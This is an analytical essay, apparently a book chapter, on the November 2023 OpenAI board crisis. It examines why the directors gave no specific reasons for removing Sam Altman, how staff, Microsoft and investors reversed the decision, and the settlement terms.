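In a statement on OpenAI's website on Friday 17 November, the directors gave the public one reason for dismissing Altman. They wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for them to do their job. They published no example then or during the rest of the five days. To pass the explanation test, they had to give the people affected reasons specific enough to assess.

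### The announcement

The directors spent most of the announcement praising Murati, thanking Altman for helping to found and build the company, and restating OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity. About the dismissal, they added only that they had reached their conclusion through a "deliberative review process" and had lost confidence in Altman's leadership.

OpenAI's board disclosed more than many boards do when a chief executive leaves. Companies often say only that the executive wants to pursue other interests. OpenAI's directors said their complaint was about Altman's honesty towards the board, but they did not say what he had failed to be candid about. The seriousness of the charge depends on that, because it could cover anything from concealing a fraud to forgetting to mention a product launch.

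Boards rarely accuse a departing chief executive publicly of dishonesty, so readers could reasonably assume that the directors had found something serious. Field called the post "strikingly vague" and recalled the conspiracy theories that followed on X.

At an all-staff meeting soon after the announcement, Sutskever presented the removal as necessary for OpenAI's AGI to benefit everyone. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, some employees took this to mean that Altman had been developing the technology too fast. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, blamed the removal on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Many members of that movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, worry about advanced AI.

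Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a breakthrough called Q*, and many readers concluded that the directors had panicked. Toner did not publicly deny the story until 2025, when she called it "totally false" in *Helen Toner*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. She said the directors knew about the research but had never received such a letter. She had kept quiet because she felt she owed OpenAI confidentiality about the work, which later became its o1 and o3 reasoning models.

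### What the directors told those who asked

OpenAI's executives immediately began asking for reasons. On Saturday, after the leadership had "multiple conversations with the board", chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told staff in a memo that he could say "definitively" that the directors had not acted over malfeasance or anything related to the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called the cause "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The full memo is in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023).

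Lightcap probably meant to calm people down, and he also told them that Murati had the leadership's full support. But his memo badly weakened the board's case, because an executive who had spoken to the directors was now telling staff that Altman had done none of the things that usually get a chief executive dismissed overnight. The board had accused Altman of being "not consistently candid," but the memo described "a breakdown in communication," without blaming anyone in particular. An employee who read both could fairly conclude that the board had dismissed a founder over a misunderstanding.

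The memo was also too sweeping on safety. Several of the directors' complaints concerned what Altman had told them about safety reviews, though they were not objecting to OpenAI's products. It isn't clear whether Lightcap was repeating what the directors had told him or drawing his own conclusion. If he had misunderstood them, they needed to correct him quickly, and there is no sign that they did.

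On Sunday night, the board sent staff a memo signed by all four directors. They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, that he had lost their trust, and that removing him was the "only path to advance and defend the mission". The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023) noted that they did not cite specific incidents. Although the directors had been hearing for two days that people wanted facts, they repeated Friday's accusation in stronger language.

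In the same memo they announced that Emmett Shear would replace Murati as interim chief executive. Murati texted Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the board's statement. According to The New York Times, the board had told Microsoft about the dismissal a minute before publishing it. Other investors found out from social media and got no further information over the weekend.

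Shear had the strongest claim to know the reasons, because the directors had chosen him and he would have to defend their decision. When he took the job, he wrote on X that he had checked their reasoning and that they had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, so they must have told him something. Yet he reportedly threatened to resign within days unless they explained the decision. They may have given him their reasons only in general terms, and he may have wanted evidence or a written explanation. He also promised an independent investigation, which he would hardly have needed if the directors had shown him convincing evidence.

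Murati also pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to her testimony as reported in Khaleej Times. She told Altman in the early hours of Monday that they had explained all their reasons to her, and later testified that the process "wasn't transparent", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported. The two accounts are compatible if she meant that the board had been open with her but not with the company.

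On Monday, staff complained in the employee letter that "despite many requests for specific facts", the board had "never provided any written evidence". *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduces the passage. Staff also wrote that the leadership team had "carefully listened to your concerns", so the executives had evidently heard some reasons in conversation, but they had nothing in writing that they could check and pass on.

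The directors did have written evidence, a 52-page memo by Sutskever. Murati had supplied most of its screenshots. Both signed the employee letter demanding resignations over missing evidence, and Murati was the first to sign. Most of the other signatories had no way of knowing that the two had compiled much of that evidence themselves.

### "Consistent with the mission"

The directors' most damaging words came in a meeting with the executive team, which Sutskever described in his deposition. The executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

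In a December 2023 interview with The Wall Street Journal, Toner said that a lawyer for OpenAI had told her she could be breaching her fiduciary duties if the company fell apart because of the board's decision. Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a republication of the interview, quotes her as saying the lawyer was claiming "it would be illegal for us not to resign immediately". She regarded this as intimidation and made the remark in reply. On her account, she was answering a claim about what the law required of the directors, not saying what they hoped would happen.

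She argued that the charity exists so that AGI will benefit all of humanity, and that the business is only one means to that end. The Decoder reports her view that the for-profit arm was not "by definition" necessary to the mission. If the business came to do more harm than good, perhaps because nobody could oversee the person running it, losing it could serve the mission better than keeping it. OpenAI's Charter contains a similar idea. It commits the company to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it.

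The argument is valid, but it establishes only that the destruction of OpenAI could be consistent with the mission. The executives were worried about whether it would be that week. Sutskever, one of the four directors who removed Altman, testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which it would be, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. The four therefore did not agree on the point.

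He had good reason to say no. If OpenAI had collapsed in November 2023, its researchers would have continued their work elsewhere, many of them probably under Altman, with no charity overseeing them. To defend that outcome, the directors would have had to argue that Altman was more dangerous at OpenAI, under a board that now distrusted him, than he would be elsewhere without such a board. Toner may have believed this, but neither her account of the remark nor Sutskever's includes that argument.

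The executives would have found the remark hard to accept even with a better argument behind it. They were responsible for some 770 jobs and years of work, and the directors had given them no specific fact about Altman that might justify putting all that at risk. By Monday morning, Murati was telling Altman that the board members "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". Staff quoted the board's remark in their letter as evidence that the directors were unfit to serve, but left out the lawyer's threat.

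Some outsiders read the board's statement more kindly. Ann Skeet (2023), who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University, accepted that employees might dislike the board's "dramatic retort" but thought the directors sincerely saw matters that way. When Toner said in 2024 that the directors had not wanted the company to fall apart either, her critics accused her of lying. Marcus replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that what the board preferred differed from what its mission allowed. He is right that the two statements are consistent, but Toner would have done much better to make both at the meeting, starting with the directors' wish to keep the company together.

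### Murati and the staff

The directors had "banked on Murati calming employees" while they looked for a permanent chief executive, according to Keach Hagey's book about Altman, quoted in Reece (2025). They also felt unable to reveal that she had given them some of their most detailed evidence. Murati could have calmed the staff most effectively by telling them that she shared the board's concerns, but the directors were keeping that secret on her behalf.

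This was the background to Toner's complaint that Murati left it to the board to "legitimize" the decision. Toner also called her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the removal. Contrary to the directors' hopes, Murati publicly supported Altman's reinstatement and did not tell staff what she had told the board.

In a document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the removal, Murati listed her complaints about Altman's management, and she apparently gave them to him. She described constant panic and changing priorities, and asked him to bring concerns to her directly because she did not want to "find out from others". In Murati's defence, someone who asks the boss in writing for specific changes may well want the boss to improve rather than leave. She could honestly believe that she had never asked for Altman's dismissal.

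Toner remembers the conversations of October 2023 differently. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she said that two executives had told the board Altman was not the right person to lead the company to AGI, that they did not believe he could or would change, and that they had spoken of "psychological abuse". She also said they had since tried to minimise their remarks. She did not name them, but her later testimony makes it fairly clear that they were Sutskever and Murati. Because she described their remarks together, the harshest may have come from Sutskever, who wanted Altman dismissed.

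Murati could have told the staff about her part without anyone's permission. If she had truthfully said on Friday that she had raised serious concerns with the board but opposed the dismissal, staff would have known that the directors had not invented their complaint. It would also have made things very uncomfortable between her and Altman if he came back. Toner told The TED AI Show that people were afraid to go against him because they had seen him retaliate. Whether or not those fears were justified, they help to explain why nobody came forward.

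The directors did not reveal that Murati, the chief technology officer, had been one of the main witnesses, even after she turned against them and naming her might have helped them. That was honourable, but it meant the staff judged the dispute without knowing her role.

### When the fuller reasons came

Toner gave the Wall Street Journal interview in early December 2023, about a week after she formally resigned. She said the problem had been a lack of trust, not AI safety, and that the directors had wanted to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". Fortune noted that she declined to discuss specific incidents, so the interview revealed very little about what Altman had done beyond what was in Friday's statement.

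A named director gave examples in May 2024. Toner and McCauley defended the dismissal in The Economist on 26 May, citing the board's duty to provide independent oversight. Two days later, The TED AI Show released the interview in which Toner gave the examples of ChatGPT, the startup fund, the inaccurate reports about safety processes and the attempt to remove her. She said there were others she could not share.

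The new board also replied in The Economist. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) quotes its members as having found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. This is evidence of how Altman treated a board that had just seen its predecessor fall, but it is little evidence of how candid he had been with the previous board.

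The most complete list comes from McCauley's deposition, which became public before the 2026 trial and which Heath excerpted. She confirmed under oath that six incidents had contributed to the decision: the stalled search for an AI safety director, the three GPT-4 approvals, the unreported test in India, the launch of ChatGPT, the misreporting of her own opinion on Toner, and the misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo.

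An employee who asked for specific facts on 17 November 2023 waited six months for examples on the record and more than two years for the list of six incidents. The directors knew about all six when they signed the dismissal.

### Reasons for the silence

The best-supported explanation is that the directors were protecting Murati, which comes from Hagey's reporting and fits the behaviour of everyone involved. But it explains only a small part of what they withheld. Of McCauley's six incidents, only the one about GPT-4 Turbo rested on screenshots. The directors had experienced the other five themselves or learned about them through their board work, and could have described them without pointing to any employee. Describing one of the five might have caused trouble with Microsoft, which had run the test in India, but that would not explain why they withheld the other four.

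Legal advice may explain more of the silence. Lawyers usually advise a board to say as little as possible about a dismissal, and witnesses at the trial blamed legal advice for the way this one went. The host of The TED AI Show said that Toner had been advised to keep quiet because of the continuing investigation. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that the board cited the same investigation when it declined to elaborate. But that investigation, by WilmerHale, was part of the settlement, so it cannot explain the directors' silence before they settled.

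When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Toner in 2025 what still limited her, she said that she had a continuing duty of confidentiality as a former director, that lawyers in pending cases could compare her statements for small discrepancies, and that some of the story involved other people's confidences. These are good reasons for a former director to be careful, but they apply much less to November 2023, when the four directors were the whole board and could decide what OpenAI disclosed. Toner and McCauley lost that power when they gave up their seats, and by the time they wanted to explain themselves, it belonged to their successors.

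The directors may also have withheld details because they feared a defamation suit, though Toner did not mention this in that answer. The risk was real, since they had accused a famous man of dishonesty. But in American law a public figure has to prove that the accuser knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts are also more lenient towards an opinion when the speaker gives true facts to support it than when the speaker hints at undisclosed ones. A short list of incidents the directors had witnessed might therefore have been safer than the vague accusation they published. They could not safely publish the parts of Sutskever's memo that nobody had verified, so their weak inquiry limited what they could explain.

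The weakest explanation for the board's silence is that the directors wanted to give Altman a dignified exit. They thanked him, and some boards keep quiet to spare a departing executive. But such silence usually follows an agreement that suits both sides, and a board trying to protect his dignity would not have called him dishonest on the company's website. Toner has not offered this reason in her interviews.

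Bloomberg's sources described a further worry that fits the evidence better. The directors feared that the public apology Altman offered for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason for the dismissal, when they thought the problems went deeper. People who object to a pattern often have this difficulty, since each example seems too small on its own. But the directors could have published several examples, and an apology would have given staff Altman's own admission that one of the complaints was true.

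The directors could have told staff on Friday that Altman had reported three safety approvals when there had been one, had not told the board about ChatGPT or his ownership of the startup fund, and had misreported one director's views while trying to remove another. This explanation would have fit in a short paragraph and exposed no employee. Altman would have had an answer to each point, many staff would have thought the incidents too minor to justify a dismissal, and the directors might well have lost anyway. But staff could have assessed the reasons, as the explanation test requires. The public statements of Friday and Sunday did not give them enough information to do so.

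### Were the directors candid?

Al-Sibai argued in *Trial by Fire*, an article for the news site Futurism, that the charge of not being "consistently candid" applied to the board itself, because neither the directors nor Murati told staff or the press what had happened behind the scenes. The comparison is partly unfair. A board cannot supervise a company unless the chief executive keeps it informed, but directors do not report to staff in that way, and every board has to keep some things confidential. The directors also believed Altman had misreported a safety approval, which is different from withholding reasons.

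The directors were truthful on the central claim. WilmerHale later accepted that their public statement reflected their actual reasons. According to Bloomberg, the directors also refused to issue a statement absolving Altman of wrongdoing, which he had asked for in the negotiations and which might have made things easier for them.

The board was less careful with the rest of the announcement. The phrase "deliberative review process" is defensible because the members had talked intensively for weeks, but most readers would take a review to mean that someone had investigated. Sutskever has since called the process rushed, and WilmerHale found that the board had not conducted a full inquiry.

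The board also wrote that it had "the utmost confidence" in Murati and expected a "seamless transition". It had not secured her agreement to defend the decision, and it replaced her two days later. Although some optimism is normal in such announcements, the board was asking staff to rely on these assurances.

The statement about Brockman was worse. The directors announced that he would step down as chairman and "remain in his role at the company", reporting to the chief executive. They did not say that they had removed him from the board, although a careful reader could infer it from his absence from their list of current directors. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal* reported that he resigned that same afternoon. The directors could truthfully have written that they hoped he would stay.

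## How employees, Microsoft and investors reversed the decision

On Tuesday the four directors agreed to bring Altman back, without a court ordering them to. They still had the formal powers they had held on Friday evening, which let them choose the chief executive, fill the empty board seats and give orders to the company that managed the business. But in between, OpenAI's employees, Microsoft and investors had made it clear that they wanted him back, and many employees had said they would leave if he did not return.

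### What the board could not command

The directors' power over appointments did not let them keep employees from leaving. California law generally voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so OpenAI's researchers could resign and start work elsewhere within days. Researchers who move usually have to leave their old employer's code and models behind, which makes them less useful elsewhere, but Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath excerpted, the 2023 agreement covered everything OpenAI developed before or during the partnership, apart from AGI, and let Microsoft place up to 20 of its own staff inside OpenAI.

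OpenAI also ran on Microsoft's computers, and Fortune reported in December 2023 that Microsoft had moved quickly to use this dependence as leverage. Microsoft hardly needed to threaten OpenAI explicitly, since OpenAI could not train its next model or keep ChatGPT running without Microsoft's cooperation.

Investors had no vote, but OpenAI needed far more money than it had and would have to ask many of them for it. Their ability to refuse to buy employees' shares mattered more that week.

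No board can force its staff to stay, but directors of an ordinary company usually have the backing of shareholders who can supply money and hire replacements. OpenAI's directors acted for humanity in general, which provided nothing the company needed from week to week and so could not put pressure on it by withholding support.

### Altman's campaign

Altman told the jury that he was in a "fog of war" after the video call. According to Lopatto and Field, he testified that he went to Brockman's house to work out how to stabilise OpenAI, and that he was still very angry when he had calls with directors about coming back.

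The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation described a more organised effort, in which Altman gathered lawyers, former colleagues, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, to plan his return. Lehane encouraged him to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist unflattering information about the directors. By one account, Altman also told Murati that his side was looking for damaging material on her and the others responsible for his removal. Altman has said he does not remember telling her this.

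Hundreds of employees publicly posted hearts to show that they wanted Altman back, and many repeated the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". The directors had decided to say very little, and nobody inside the company made their case.

The executives also sided with Altman, and by Sunday Murati, Lightcap and Kwon were pressing for a new board. Employees had no independent way to judge the dispute, so they had good reason to follow these managers, who had spoken to the directors.

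The directors began to bargain within a day. The Verge reported on Saturday that they had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had let a deadline pass. *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reported that on Sunday the talks were stuck on what role he would have and who would sit on the board. Altman later texted Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He may have exaggerated, but the directors were plainly discussing terms. Negotiating was probably a mistake unless they meant to settle, because it showed everyone pressing them that pressure worked.

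Field, drawing on the trial exhibits, described 78 text messages that Murati and Altman exchanged over 14 hours from Sunday evening to Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. He also offered to "just walk away if that helps" and asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter.

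That question shows that Altman knew about the letter before the board received it and was discussing with the interim chief executive when to use it. The signatures could still be sincere, since most petitions have organisers. But the letter was part of a negotiation to which Altman was a party.

### The approach to Anthropic

To uphold Altman's removal, the directors could either find a chief executive the staff would accept or hand OpenAI's work to an organisation the board trusted. They briefly considered doing both through Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had led research at OpenAI until 2020.

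Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people briefed on the matter who said that the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies, and that he had declined both. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* reported that he turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. According to The Information, Sutskever said in his deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger but then raised practical obstacles. Both accounts can be right, since Anthropic may have been interested at first and then decided that a merger wouldn't work. Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, had announced a large investment in Anthropic two months earlier, so the obstacles would have been serious.

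It is less clear who proposed what. In his deposition, Sutskever named Toner as the merger's main supporter. After the deposition came out, she wrote on X that she "wasn't the one who made the board <> Anthropic call happen" and disputed his recollection that other directors had supported a merger. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her post, which did not say who arranged the call.

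Her testimony is a little more favourable to the idea than her post. Lopatto and Field report her saying that she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", and that the directors had also discussed making Amodei chief executive. She did not contradict herself, since she could consider the option without supporting it. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a machine-written summary of an AOL report on the trial, reports that former directors called the merger "extremely risky". This is consistent with Toner's version, but the summary is a poor source.

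Anthropic's side of the story has come only from unnamed people and from Sutskever's memory of the call. Most likely, the directors, who alone could offer the job of chief executive, contacted Amodei about it, and the merger came up because he already had a company to run. This is a guess, but if it is right, Sutskever and Toner could both have given honest accounts, because one person could have suggested calling Amodei and another could have raised the merger.

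A merger would not have saved the directors. The staff were already angry that the board had replaced their chief executive without explanation, and giving the company to a competitor would probably not have calmed them.

### Shear's appointment

After Amodei declined, the directors approached Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. Both reportedly refused. On Sunday night the board gave the job to Shear.

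By then the directors had lost confidence in Murati, their interim chief executive. She had set about rehiring Altman and Brockman, and she told Altman that D'Angelo knew. An interim chief executive can normally hire people, but only the board can choose her successor. It is understandable that the directors replaced her, since she was using the authority they had given her to undo their decision to remove Altman.

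By replacing Murati, the directors also lost the only person on their side whom the staff knew. Murati described Shear to Altman as a "rando twitch guy". Dozens of employees announced their resignations, and in the letter the next day staff wrote that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company". Shear was a reasonable candidate on paper because he had run a large company and had no obligation to Altman. But he had never worked at OpenAI, and the directors were asking him to persuade 770 people in a few hours to accept a decision that they had not fully explained to him or to the staff.

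### Microsoft's offer to hire everyone

Nadella had no warning of the removal and testified that a director should have called him, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and strategic partner. The Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* reports that he told the jury he never received "a specific answer" about the directors' reasons. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he suspected there might have been some "jealousies". He had a commercial interest in keeping Altman and no specific complaint about Altman's conduct to weigh against it.

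The American Bazaar reported Nadella's testimony that Microsoft almost immediately began making a backup plan to hire OpenAI's top executives and much of its staff. He said his biggest worry was that the people leaving had started to talk about founding a new company. He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from going to Google or to Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the court. Nadella had announced that both men were joining Microsoft by 3:46 a.m. New York time on Monday, when Fortune published Robison's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023). Microsoft then offered a job to every OpenAI employee.

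Nadella described Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff as a way to avoid losing the people behind the technology. The offer also put the most pressure on the board, because it removed the main obstacle to a mass resignation. Employees who threaten to quit together usually have to find separate jobs, and each knows the others might not follow through. OpenAI's staff could move as a group to one employer that had the computers, a licence to their existing work and their old boss.

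Employees who left would also have given up valuable shares, and Microsoft was discussing that loss too. Heath describes a text exchange in which Lightcap told Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost an estimated $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure is nearly twice the roughly $13 billion that Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. No evidence shows that Microsoft promised to pay either amount.

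The expense of Nadella's own plan is a reason to think he would much rather have had Altman back at OpenAI. He was careful to keep both possibilities open. On Monday evening, when Altman was supposedly a Microsoft employee, Nadella said that "surprises are bad" and signalled that Microsoft would have a bigger part in OpenAI's governance (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

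Nadella was mediating between Altman and the directors while Microsoft was OpenAI's main supplier, its biggest investor and Altman's prospective employer. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported Nadella's admission that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two of them, and one of the 14 later joined the board. Nadella called Microsoft's input "suggestions". Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, so its input was not formally binding, but the negotiators could not easily ignore the company that ran OpenAI's computers.

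Nadella also said publicly that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". He told the jury he meant the computing power under OpenAI's models, the service through which customers reached them, and products such as Copilot that Microsoft built on top. He was trying to reassure customers that their services would continue if OpenAI disappeared. But the directors could conclude from the same facts that if they let OpenAI collapse, its technology and probably most of its staff would go to Microsoft, where the charity would have no say.

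### The tender offer

OpenAI was a private company, and its employees could sell their stakes only when it arranged for someone to buy them. In November 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead such a purchase, known as a tender offer, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Earlier sales under Altman had tripled the company's valuation. His removal put the tender offer in doubt, along with a possible second sale for early investors. Thrive went ahead after he returned.

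Investors therefore had leverage over the staff as well as the board. Thrive did not need to threaten anyone, because no buyer would pay an $86 billion price for a company about to lose its workforce. Bloomberg reported that Thrive and Microsoft were seeking Altman's return. Two other investors, Tiger Global and Sequoia Capital, reportedly also worked to bring him back, and investors drew up a list of possible new directors that included Bret Taylor.

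Lightcap's figure of $25 billion, divided evenly among 770 people, comes to about $32 million each. The real distribution was very uneven, since executives and early recruits held far more than people who had joined that year, and some of the total may have belonged to former staff. But many employees could expect the tender offer to change their lives, and they had learned on a Friday afternoon that it might not happen.

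### The employee letter

The letter went out on Monday 20 November. Its signatories wrote that they might resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary "imminently" unless every director resigned, Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, and the board appointed two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Will Hurd.

Early reports that morning gave about 500 signatures, roughly two-thirds of the company, and the number passed 700 during the day. The usual final figure is 745 of about 770 employees. Field gives more than 750, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says only that more than 700 signed. The sources probably counted at different times. Both of the higher figures are about 97% of the staff.

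It is rare for 97% of a company's staff to agree on anything, so the share who signed the petition may be much higher than the share who believed in it. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose an employee has shares worth $1 million if OpenAI survives and nothing if it collapses. Her signature makes the board 0.1 percentage points more likely to give way. If she signs and the board wins, it may punish her. If she refuses and Altman wins, he or his allies may hold it against her. Either form of retaliation would cost her $100,000. All these probabilities depend on how many colleagues have already signed.

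| Staff who have signed | Chance of collapse if the board holds out | Gain to her shares from signing | Expected cost of signing | Expected cost of not signing | Net gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $100 | $5,000 (5% risk) | $0 | −$4,900 |
| 50% | 60% | $600 | $400 (0.4% risk) | $1,000 (1% risk) | $1,200 |
| 95% | 90% | $900 | $0 | $5,000 (5% risk) | $5,900 |

The gain to her shares is the tenth of a percentage point multiplied by the chance of collapse and by $1 million. It rises as more people sign because the threat to leave becomes more believable and the company more fragile. Signing also becomes less risky, since no board can punish hundreds of people, while refusing becomes riskier because Altman's side can notice it more easily.

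Early on, only people with strong convictions or very large stakes would sign. Once half the company has signed, an employee who cares only about money signs too, even with no fear of Altman, because $600 is more than $400. A colleague who thinks the directors were right, and would give up $2,000 to keep her name off the letter, still refuses at that point. At 95% she signs out of fear, since the gain to her shares is only $900 and would not be enough by itself. If her shares were worth $10 million, the gain would be $9,000 and she would sign for the money alone.

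The 97% of employees who signed the letter may have done so because nearly all of them wanted Altman back, or because a committed minority signed first and the rest followed. The final count doesn't show which happened. The order in which people signed would help, as would evidence of what they did before the letter existed.

### Conviction, money and fear

The best evidence that some people acted from conviction is that Brockman and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. They put a great deal of money at risk without being asked to. Hundreds of others declared their support under their own names over the weekend. Altman had also led the company through the most successful year any of them had seen, so they had reason to resent losing him without an explanation, even without a financial motive.

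The timing of the tender offer, the size of the stakes and Lightcap's estimate show that staff had a strong financial reason to want the crisis over, but they don't show what motivated any given employee. Financial motives are also hard to distinguish from belief in OpenAI's work, because either would have led an employee to want the company to survive, and by Monday Altman's return looked like the surest way to save it.

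Toner attributed the revolt partly to fear of retaliation, which she described in a May 2024 interview reported by Hetzner. She also argued that staff had heard of only two possible outcomes, Altman's immediate return with a new board or the destruction of the company, when others were available.

Toner had obvious reasons to discount a petition against her, and she named no employee who had signed out of fear. But parts of her claim have some support. Murati said that Altman had reacted badly to her criticism, staff had approached the board warily before the removal, and his alleged warning about damaging material was aimed at the most important person in the revolt. Zvi writes that most of OpenAI's strongest alignment researchers left afterwards and calls this effectively a purge. Departures are weak evidence of retaliation, though, since people also leave companies whose direction they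 dislike.

Helen Toner's claim that employees saw only two outcomes, Altman's return or OpenAI's collapse, is stronger than her claim that they feared retaliation. It could be true even if nobody threatened them, as long as they lacked information, and the directors were responsible for much of what they didn't know. The board could have told staff, for example, that the tender offer might go ahead under another chief executive. Employees who heard only that OpenAI would collapse without Altman were in effect deciding whether the company should survive.

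Employees probably began the revolt out of conviction, and money and fear that OpenAI would collapse help to explain why almost all of them joined. Fear of Altman may have influenced some senior people who had criticised him, but nobody has produced evidence that it influenced hundreds of employees.

### Sutskever changes sides

On Monday, Sutskever signed the letter, which called for every director to resign, including him. He also wrote publicly that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions". He later voted to reinstate Altman.

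Sutskever gave the same reason for changing sides each time lawyers asked him. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reported that he said at the trial he had feared OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not. He also told the court he felt he had put his life into OpenAI. According to Reuters, he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and the staff. Sutskever, the only director who worked at OpenAI, therefore learned late how badly the decision was going.

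Sutskever's financial stake was another possible reason for his reversal. The difference between Lightcap's two estimates implies that his vested shares were worth about $4 billion in November 2023. He denied having worried about them, and he already held them when he voted for the removal. But he had not expected the staff to mind much, so on the Thursday he may not have thought the shares were in danger. OpenAI's collapse would have destroyed both his life's work and his fortune, and he may not know himself how much each influenced him.

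After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had a legal majority, because the removal of Altman and Brockman had left a board of four. But Sutskever had been their main link to the staff and had written their most detailed evidence. Murati understood this at once and texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to having the board resign. When Scott asked, "For real this time?", she answered that it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition".

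### Murati's part in the revolt

Murati's messages during the revolt fit her testimony that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive, whatever she thought of him as a manager. She also took an active part in the revolt. She was the first to sign the letter, which she called "our petition", kept Altman informed of the board's position through the night, and told him she was "hoping Satya can help undo this". On Monday morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the whole team because it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Competitors were ready to hire, and researchers who went to several companies would be almost impossible to bring back together.

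Murati gave her clearest account in June 2026, at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco. According to 凤凰网科技, she said she felt she had to act quickly once she realised the board's decision could be catastrophic, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not.

She knew the staff better than any of the directors did, and her June statement is consistent with what she and Sutskever had said under oath. But it also justifies her own behaviour, and nobody can check it. Zvi argues the opposite, that OpenAI could easily have moved forward under a different chief executive if Altman had not threatened to destroy it. This seems unlikely to have been easy, since senior researchers resigned within hours, before the directors had made most of their mistakes.

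But Zvi is right that the danger came from people's own choices. OpenAI would have fallen apart because people left, and each person's decision depended on what the others, above all the executives, said they would do. By Monday morning, Murati was probably correct about where things were heading, but on Friday afternoon the outcome was still open, and she had more influence over it than anyone except Altman.

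### What the revolt proves about legitimacy

The revolt shows that the decision had no legitimacy inside OpenAI in the sociological sense that Fallon distinguished, because the people it affected did not accept it. It is also fair evidence that the board did too little to consult employees and explain its decision. The signatories complained about the process as well as the result, and they were right that the directors had given them no specific facts.

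The employees' letter is much weaker evidence about whether Altman deserved to lose his job. Most of the hundreds who signed had worked with him but had never seen what he told the directors about safety reviews or what he said privately to his executives. Sutskever and Murati, the signatories who had seen most of this, did not take back their complaints. At the trial Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and Murati swore that he had been "creating chaos" and at times had deceived her, as Khaleej Times reported. They signed to save the company, so their signatures do not show that they thought the directors had been wrong about him.

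The staff also had no standing to decide the matter for the charity. Employees and investors had joined OpenAI on the understanding that its board might act against their interests for the sake of the mission. The designers of that power should have expected them to object to its first serious use. Employees were entitled to resign together and say why, and Microsoft was entitled to hire them. But the charity existed for the public, which had no part in the negotiation except through the directors, and employees demanded in their letter that all the directors resign.

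A secret ballot, held after staff had read the directors' specific complaints, would have been better evidence of employees' views. Staff could have voted without worrying about being watched, and Altman's critics would have found it hard to dismiss a vote for his return. The tender offer would still have influenced the result.

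## The settlement and the later inquiries

The four directors still had the legal power to refuse Altman's return on Tuesday 21 November, and they used it to bargain. These were the terms:

- Altman returned as chief executive, and Brockman came back to the company with him.
- Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. Sutskever stayed at OpenAI as an employee.
- D'Angelo kept his seat.
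- Bret Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers joined as a director.
- Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back.
- Altman accepted an outside investigation into his alleged conduct.

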